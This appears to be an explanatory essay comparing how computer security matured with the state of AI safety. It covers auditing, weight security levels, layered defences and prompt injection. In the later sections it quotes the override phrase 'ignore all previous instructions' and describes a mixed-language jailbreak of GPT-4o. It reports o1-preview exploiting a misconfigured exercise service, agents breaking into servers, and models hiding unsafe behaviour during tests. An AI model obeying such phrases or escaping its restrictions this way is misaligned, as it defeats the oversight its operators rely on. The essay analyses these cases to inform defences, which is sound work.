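OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no details of the information involved.

These statements don't show who is right. A company has good reasons to control what information employees share outside it, since a careless message to an evaluator could reveal an unfixed vulnerability or a trade secret. It can also investigate a leak without trying to obstruct an audit. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, employees who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. The auditor would then learn mainly what managers chose to reveal, even if it owned no shares in the company and had many other clients.

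Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements on what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with an independent mediator for disputes. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and would face penalties for leaking it. Employees would have protected channels for reporting problems. If the agreement also listed what staff could share and with whom, both the company and an employee it accused of breaking the rules could cite the relevant terms. The six signatories could include such terms in the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December.

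## Why AI safety lacks what security built

The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors, but nobody has yet agreed who is qualified. AI safety has few settled institutions, and there are four plausible explanations. The field may be too young, or too few buyers may demand proof of safety. Its origins in machine learning, philosophy and online forums may have given it the wrong habits. Or the task may be harder than in security, because nobody can fully specify what a safe model would do.

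### Twenty-nine years to number the faults

The table counts security's years from the Ware report of 1970, and AI safety's from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

| Institution | Security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Government requirements or framework | Orange Book, 1983: 13 years | NIST's AI framework, 2023: 7 years |
| Coordination of reports | CERT/CC, 1988: 18 years | FLARE-AI, launched as a demonstration in 2026: 10 years |
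| Management-system standard | BS 7799, 1995: 25 years | ISO/IEC 42001, 2023: 7 years |
| Shared numbers for faults | CVE, 1999: 29 years | None after 10 years |
| Common severity score | CVSS, 2005: 35 years | None after 10 years |

Security had none of these ten years after the Ware report, so AI safety is ahead of where security was at the same age. It could copy security's documents, and some of them are easy to write. On a Lawfare podcast, Choi described NIST's basic framework for cybersecurity, software and AI as planning for risks, measuring or detecting them, and then remedying them. An agency can publish such an outline before anyone knows what to measure. Numbering faults and scoring their severity takes longer because people have to agree about each fault.

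The comparison also depends on the starting date chosen for AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. AI safety is 66 years old if counted from that essay, ten years older than security, but only four if counted from the release of ChatGPT. A recent date seems fairer than Wiener's because the Ware report dealt with computers that people were already sharing.

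Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, writes that safety norms for a new technology have often taken decades to mature, and often meet resistance even once they are well established. That makes AI safety's position look normal, but time alone doesn't produce standards or institutions. The security field was 18 years old when CERT/CC was created, and the reason for creating it was the Internet worm.

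### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

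Customers might be expected to punish careless sellers by going elsewhere. Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market to explain why they often don't. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the chances are even will offer the average:

0.5 × $3,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $2,000

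When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay what a good car is worth, so owners of good cars don't sell. Buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to the $1,000 a bad car is worth. The maker of a pharmacy chatbot has a similar problem. If it pays for months of extra testing, it has to charge more than its competitor, even if the pharmacy can't tell the two products apart.

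Software sellers also gain a lot from being first, because switching later is expensive for customers. Anderson therefore thought it was perfectly rational in many markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

Security partly escaped this trap because some customers were powerful enough to demand proof. The Pentagon wanted ratings, card companies set security rules for payment systems, and insurers had reason to ask about the risks they covered. The Orange Book's history supports this explanation, since C2 ratings multiplied once federal agencies had a deadline, while demand for the higher classes stayed low. CVE spread without a deadline because customers already wanted to match results from different scanners.

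AI developers face weaker demands. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries get companies to follow security standards, and listed enforcement as one of four essential elements. The White House accord has no enforcement, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

Demand for a certificate can also lower its quality. Under the Orange Book, the American government evaluated products for its own use, but under ITSEC and then the Common Criteria, the vendor paid for the evaluation. Anderson called this change "pernicious" because it encouraged vendors to shop around for the easiest evaluator. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and did not find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them, though disputed cases are bound to look worse than the rest.

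*Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, an essay by someone who has worked in several certification markets, predicts the same trouble with AI audits, because the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor.

In Anderson's comparison with car dealers, the sellers know which cars are bad. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers, and calls the result a "market for silver bullets". It discusses a Forrester study in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post admits that the study doesn't settle the argument with Anderson. The distinction matters for AI because a law can make developers disclose dangers they know about and keep quiet. If developers don't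 know how dangerous their models are, a disclosure law will produce little until someone works out how to measure the danger.

### Forums, philanthropy and few replications

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community held together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, follow a forum's debates into a job at an AI company, and then use research from the same forum to make models safer.

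In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the research began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Many of the people the researchers found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, philosophy or physics. Ahmed's list doesn't include auditing or accident investigation, which might have led people to build inspection bodies. But a search that starts from one donor's grants tends to find the kind of people that donor liked. Ahmed is also an open critic and said established institutions had fallen for "hype".

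Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why many AI safety researchers avoided peer review. Peer review takes about three months even at the fastest conferences, and Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, likened three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere. Posting on forums is faster, but the article warns that a small circle of friends, colleagues and funders may mistake its own consensus for truth. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, belongs to that circle and has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

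Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review describes the field differently. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383.

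Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training data is mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary technological safety and shouldn't be equated with existential risk.

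Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method partly determined this result. The word "robust" brings in a lot of work on noisy data, and they acknowledge that their review left out the forums where much of Ahmed's community publishes. The two studies therefore describe different but overlapping groups. An organisation writing standards for "AI safety" would have to decide which of them to invite.

Another division separates safety researchers from those who work on AI ethics, which includes the question of who is accountable for harm. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the study classified researchers by the papers they had written, and co-authors automatically share part of their classification.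 The division still matters for building institutions, since an auditing profession needs people who understand accountability as well as people who can test models.

Alignment researchers also seem to rarely check each other's work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, although nine discussed their uncertainty or remaining risks. Because the sample is so small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

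These habits probably slow AI safety down, but similar ones didn't stop security. Bugtraq was a mailing list without journal peer review, and CVE followed six years later. A small circle also wrote the Orange Book. The difference may be that a stranger could often test an attack published on Bugtraq by running it. Claims about whether a model has dangerous goals are much harder to check that way.

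### What would a safe model do?

The Orange Book could at least state a definite rule: someone with a Secret clearance must not read a Top Secret file. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats the choice of language for writing AI safety requirements as a research topic. Participants wanted a language that could express absolute and statistical requirements, as well as abstract ones such as making people feel safe. For the pharmacy's chatbot, "never exceed the dose on the packet" is absolute and "fail less than once in a million conversations" is statistical. An abstract requirement might be that parents feel safe using it, but it is hard to say what test would show that they do.

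Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews, found that many interviewees accepted the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but such views met more opposition than the interviewer had expected.

Without a specification, AI developers use substitutes, mostly thresholds for what a model can do. These thresholds may show that a harm is possible, but not how likely or severe it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the limits that British regulators use for nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

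Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. If a company accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than the last one, the risk could more than double after eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14) without any model failing the test.

Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. An advanced model might also hide unsafe behaviour during a test, a problem that aircraft and nuclear engineers largely don't have. Standards are also slow to write compared with how fast models change. Models change within months, but the committee behind EN 18286 took five years to finish its first requested standard, and ChatGPT came out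 in the second of those years.

The lack of a full specification would explain why security's attempts to certify whole products failed, though CVE avoided the problem by numbering individual faults. It also explains why nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe. It doesn't explain why nobody has set a maximum rate at which a model may recommend dangerous doses, because the dose on the medicine's packet is already a specification.

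### An older discipline that AI safety mostly ignored

If Dobbe of Delft University of Technology is right, AI safety is immature partly by choice. Engineers have managed the dangers of software for decades through system safety, a discipline that identifies hazards and controls them by design, analysis and management. Its practitioners study operators, managers, training and law as well as code. Dobbe complains that most AI safety work covers only models and their outputs.

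Dobbe's central lesson, that reliability and safety are different, comes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. A single component can be reliable, but safety depends on how the whole system behaves. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help a government persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

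By this standard, much of the research in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review concerns reliability. A classifier that copes with noisy data is more reliable, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on where people use it. The review shows that AI researchers share many of safety engineering's concerns, but it doesn't show that they use its methods. Ziosi and colleagues find that the application of system safety and established risk management to frontier AI "remains comparatively limited", although some researchers have begun to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation.

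Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to AI. Steel limits what a bridge-builder can attempt, but programmers can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe considers general-purpose AI the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe would use simpler models or no AI for many safety-critical jobs.

This advice is weaker for general-purpose models, because system safety starts from a known use and their developers don't have one. System safety has also been less useful so far against a model that behaves well only during testing.

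The pharmacy, however, knows what its chatbot is for. It can check every dose the chatbot recommends against the packet, send doubtful questions to a pharmacist and decide who may switch the chatbot off. None of this requires a breakthrough in understanding models, so the youth of the field doesn't excuse companies that skip such steps.

### Too early or too late

Setting a standard before people know what to require can do harm. One danger is the false assurance that Khlaaf saw in the term "red teaming". Anderson describes a legal danger. If someone forged your digital signature, you would want a court to order the release of the signing product's documentation so that your experts could look for a flaw. The judge may be less willing to order this if the product has a certificate, which would then protect the vendor and weaken your case.

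Navaie's proposed code would make research auditable by requiring researchers to document their evidence so that outsiders can check and challenge it. It would not include certification that a model is safe.

In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, argues that failing to govern AI in real time will "lock in systems that are flawed by design". According to Stewart Gloster, cybersecurity matured by accepting uncertainty and turning best practice into standards it could adapt. This describes only part of security's history, since the Orange Book was not very adaptable.

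There is still good evidence that bad habits quickly become hard to change. Microsoft built access controls into Windows NT, but Anderson wrote in 2001 that they were often irrelevant, because most applications ran with an administrator's privileges or needed equally powerful services. Tightening the rules later can break products built that way. Companies that now give AI agents wide access to files and accounts may be creating the same problem.

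How long to wait should depend on how easily people can undo a mistake. The maintainers of a reporting form can add a missing field next year, and researchers who publish their test records lose little if a better format comes along. Certifying a model as safe is harder to undo, because customers, insurers and courts may already have relied on the certificate.

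## Which security methods carry over to AI models

Methods for guarding files and computers carry over to AI models almost unchanged, because a model is a set of files on computers. Threat modelling, layered defence and access limits need some adaptation. Other methods barely apply, and security helps least with a model's own behaviour, where a trained network differs most from ordinary software.

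### Guarding the weights

RAND (2024) cites estimates that explain why someone would steal a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Protecting a model's weights is a familiar kind of problem for security teams. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, lists 38 ways to attack the weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, breaking into buildings and recruiting employees, which threaten any organisation that holds valuable secrets.

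RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | – |
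| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

Limiting outgoing data suits AI particularly well because a model's weights are far larger than the text it writes. If the weights take up two terabytes and only one megabyte can leave each second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them. Some of RAND's experts called this measure incredibly useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

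Experts largely agreed on security levels SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others thought no level of security was enough against the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard adds to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, which shows that much of the work is ordinary security. Model weights would stay in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips, so that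 companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. They also warn that outside training data may contain hidden attacks, which nobody can yet detect reliably. Ordinary security helps less here because the company itself brings in the harmful text as data, and the model learns from it. Research ideas are also hard to guard because, as a later RAND report notes, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

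### Why companies stop short of the higher levels

Developers have been slow to commit to the stronger measures. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a "Security Level 2+" for models that people could badly misuse. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), this level builds on RAND's SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But the framework also lets the company accept a different level of security if, for example, that level matches what others apply to similar models, and if every developer did the same, none would have to improve its security.

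Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for security at roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks it might fall behind its competitors if it did, and that this would be bad for safety.

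Other industries have had similar trouble. In another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how American regulators and industry groups get companies to protect sensitive data and dangerous sites. They say they studied seven sets of rules, though one table lists eight, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards. They also reviewed earlier research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

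All the schemes had four elements: an overseer with enough authority and staff, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. When one of these was weak, companies complied less:

- The electricity industry's rules were voluntary at first, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry body power to penalise them.
- Defence contractors could certify their own compliance until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that basics such as multifactor authentication were missing.
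- The office that enforces the rules on health records had only 60 investigators at one point, for more than a million organisations.

Mitch and colleagues outline four policy options for AI security. Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government penetration tests and fines. Federal agencies could use only AI from authorised developers. An industry consortium could certify its members. Or the government could share intelligence and expertise with companies that want it. Mitch and colleagues expect the first option to provide the most security at the highest cost, and the last to provide the least security at the lowest cost. They don't recommend one, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become.

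The study is better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which scheme protects best, because companies publish little about how well their security works. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers. Still, the cases are a good reason to doubt security promises that nobody checks.

### Threat models, layers and permissions

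In a threat model, a security team writes down who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends this to AI developers as one of three ways to find gaps in their defences. The other two are to list the safety activities a developer must perform, and to go through a model's life from design to monitoring and decide what to do at each stage.

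A catalogue of attackers' methods leaves out accidents, a list of activities doesn't show which threats it covers, and a plan organised by stages can omit work needed at every stage, such as guarding against insiders. Ee and colleagues applied the activity-based and stage-based approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023. They found gaps in monitoring after release and in using risk assessments to decide whether to release a model.

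Developers have since addressed some of this. Google DeepMind now starts with a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and works out how a model could contribute to it. It then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need and tests for them before the first public release. A threat model usually covers attacks on an organization's own systems, such as a bank's, but an AI developer also has to consider how attackers could use its product to harm other people. Ee and colleagues had proposed cataloguing both kinds of threat.

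With layered defence, no single safeguard has to work every time. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and use a second model to screen requests and a third to screen answers. If each layer independently misses 10% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through (0.1^3), but if the same attacks fool all three layers, one in ten gets through.

AI models may well share blind spots. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-4o in Japanese about tools for damaging a car. The model refused, but it answered when the question also requested a reply in English. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's safety training may have had no examples that mixed the two languages. A screening model trained on the same examples could miss the request too. The pharmacy would therefore gain more from a different kind of layer, such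 as software that compares each dose with the packet, than from another similar model.

The principle of least privilege gives each person or program only the access needed for its job. An engineer can usually list what an ordinary program needs, but this is harder for an AI agent because its tasks keep changing. Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. The office assistant that leaked a file, for example, had permission to read files, read web pages and send messages. Its employer could block messages to outside addresses once the assistant had read an outside page, but staff would then have to approve some harmless messages.

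Anthropic recommends similar limits, including restricted access, code review and monitoring, for AI systems that could sabotage the company developing them. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

### Patches and redesigns

These methods are ways to contain a model that may misbehave. Some security specialists argue that developers should instead remove whole classes of failure by design. *Security Mindset*, a post by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, draws this lesson from an organisation that hired the author to test its website every year.

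The website had a flaw called cross-site scripting, in which text typed by one visitor can run as code in another visitor's browser. Each year the author reported an example and the developers wrote a filter to block it, but the next year a slightly different example worked. The proper repair was to encode all visitors' text so that browsers would display it and never run it, which would also have stopped attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

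The post argues that AI alignment won't happen by accident either. A system that wasn't designed to resist a particular failure will eventually fail that way, and a growing list of blocked prompts resembles the website's filters. The author still thinks people should keep such lists, because the software industry needed many examples before it understood the proper fix. AI researchers may have fewer chances to learn this way if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

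The author later looked for ways to make entire classes of web vulnerability impossible, and found practical methods for only about 80% of those classes. The methods often took dangerous functions away from programmers, and AI researchers might not accept similar restrictions.

### What would a memory-safe model be?

Williams-King and colleagues use the best-known case of removing a class of fault, which is memory errors. In the programming language C, a programmer can reserve space for 100 numbers and accidentally write a 101st, which overwrites whatever is stored next. Attackers can use such mistakes to take control of the program. Williams-King and colleagues say memory errors make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, though that figure fits products written in C and C++ better than software in general.

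Decades of defences failed to end attacks that exploit memory errors. Languages such as Rust, Go and Python largely prevent these attacks by checking or restricting how programs use memory, though programmers using them still make other kinds of mistakes.

Attacks on programs written in C often work by getting a computer to treat data as instructions. Prompt injection is similar because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream. Williams-King and colleagues write that the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" overrode OpenAI's instructions to its models for 22 months, until July 2024. OpenAI then trained a model to give the developer's instructions priority, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will do so, and people still found ways around it.

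An exact equivalent of a memory-safe language would be a model that could never follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. This is hard to build because what a model reads has to affect what it writes, as when it summarizes a web page.

Developers can put a firmer boundary outside the model. For example, one model could read the employee's request and choose the actions, while a second, with no access to files or email, summarises the web page. If ordinary software kept the summary away from the first model, a hidden instruction on the page couldn't make the assistant send a file. The instruction could still make the summary false, so this design, like a safe language, would remove one class of fault and leave others.

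Williams-King and colleagues want to go further by having an AI system supply a proof that a proposed action is safe, which simple software could check. A valid proof would hold however intelligent the system was. But someone first has to define "safe" precisely, and they acknowledge that human intentions are hard to formalise. Even the pharmacy's dose limit has this problem, because software can block any number above the one on the packet but has no number to check in an instruction like "give her a little extra".

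Careful engineering is also expensive. According to the cited figures, ordinary professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, or 6,000 to 20,000 in a program of 400,000 lines. NASA got a program of that size down to about four bugs, at a cost of roughly $30 million a year.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The website's developers could have fixed their flaw by changing the code that displayed visitors' text. A model has no equivalent line of code, and retraining it may alter other answers too. The precedent from image recognition is discouraging, because researchers wrote roughly 9,000 papers on small changes to pictures that fool a classifier and, according to Williams-King and colleagues, never found a satisfactory lasting defence. This objection applies only to repairs inside the model, not to a boundary in the software around it.

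The model itself might also work against the people who installed it. Thiergart and colleagues call a misaligned model a distinct form of insider threat. They expect many defences against spies to help, but their draft doesn't yet include any measures specifically for misaligned models.

Some defences against human insiders would need changes to work on AI models. Companies often require two people to approve a critical operation, because a dishonest employee would then have to find an accomplice. Two copies of one model may make the same decision without coordinating. The threat of prison doesn't deter a model, but its developer can copy it and test it thousands of times, which no employer can do with a person.

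A model that behaved well only during tests would resemble some malicious software that security specialists already face. Williams-King and colleagues describe programs that look for signs of a simulated computer, such as an unusually small hard drive, and do nothing until they reach a real one.

Other critics question the habit of assuming the worst. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in a 2023 podcast interview that people with a deep "security mindset" might try working on alignment. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he meant people who encrypt a file of passwords but also assume that a thief will get it anyway, so they make sure it contains only scrambled versions.

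Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied to the interview in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope argued that security is an unusual field because intelligent opponents search for every flaw, and that alignment need not involve such an opponent unless developers create one. Pope also thinks that intuitions from other kinds of engineering are unreliable for neural networks, and there is evidence for this. Deleting part of a program usually breaks it, but Andreas Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that some image-recognition networks worked almost as well with an entire layer missing.

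Security work may be useful practice for alignment even if no model ever turns hostile, because AI already has human opponents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, expects that attackers will probably cause any serious failure deliberately before it arises naturally.

A system can also look for gaps without being hostile. In a hacking exercise OpenAI set for its o1-preview model, the computer it was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured service that controlled the exercise and used it to start the target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Developers therefore have good reason to expect a capable agent to find weaknesses in its restrictions.

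Neither incident shows that training usually produces a model that wants to cause a catastrophe, so Pope's objection still applies to that claim. Worst-case thinking suits decisions about how to store weights or what an agent may access, because somebody or something will probably test those limits. Researchers can't use it to work out how often training goes wrong, and have to study trained models instead.

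### Can anyone test a claim of security?

In *Science, Security and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot compared security research with the standards of older sciences and argued that security itself may not be a mature science. A break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can rule out a successful attack later.

It is equally hard to show that a precaution is unnecessary. For years, security staff told people to change their passwords regularly and include symbols. An office that ignored this advice and had no break-ins might just have been lucky, so advice of this kind tends to accumulate. NIST dropped both password rules in 2017, after studies showed that people responded to them in predictable ways, for example by changing one digit.

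Herley and van Oorschot also warn against relying too much on mathematical proofs. A proof applies to a simplified description of a system, and someone still has to check that the description matches the real system. For example, a proof that a program never leaks its password file does not rule out an employee reading a password out over the phone.

RAND's security levels have the same weakness. Its experts may be right that stopping a leading state requires eight independent layers rather than six, but nobody has tested this. RAND presents the levels as rough benchmarks, not a complete standard, and a company that adopts them should treat them that way.

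Narrower security claims can be tested. Lancaster University's tests of the Cyber Essentials controls, for example, could have shown that the controls stopped few attacks. AI developers can also make testable claims if they are more specific than "Our chatbot is safe", which rules out almost nothing. For example, "Our chatbot recommends more than the dose on the packet in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations with customers about these medicines" could turn out to be false, and about 30,000 representative conversations without an error would be good evidence for it.

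People who warn that a model is dangerous should be just as specific. If someone says that a model is hiding its real goals, every well-behaved answer can count as part of the deception, so no result can refute the claim. A researcher could instead predict that the model will break a particular rule more often when it has no sign that it is being tested, and then compare its test results with records of ordinary use.
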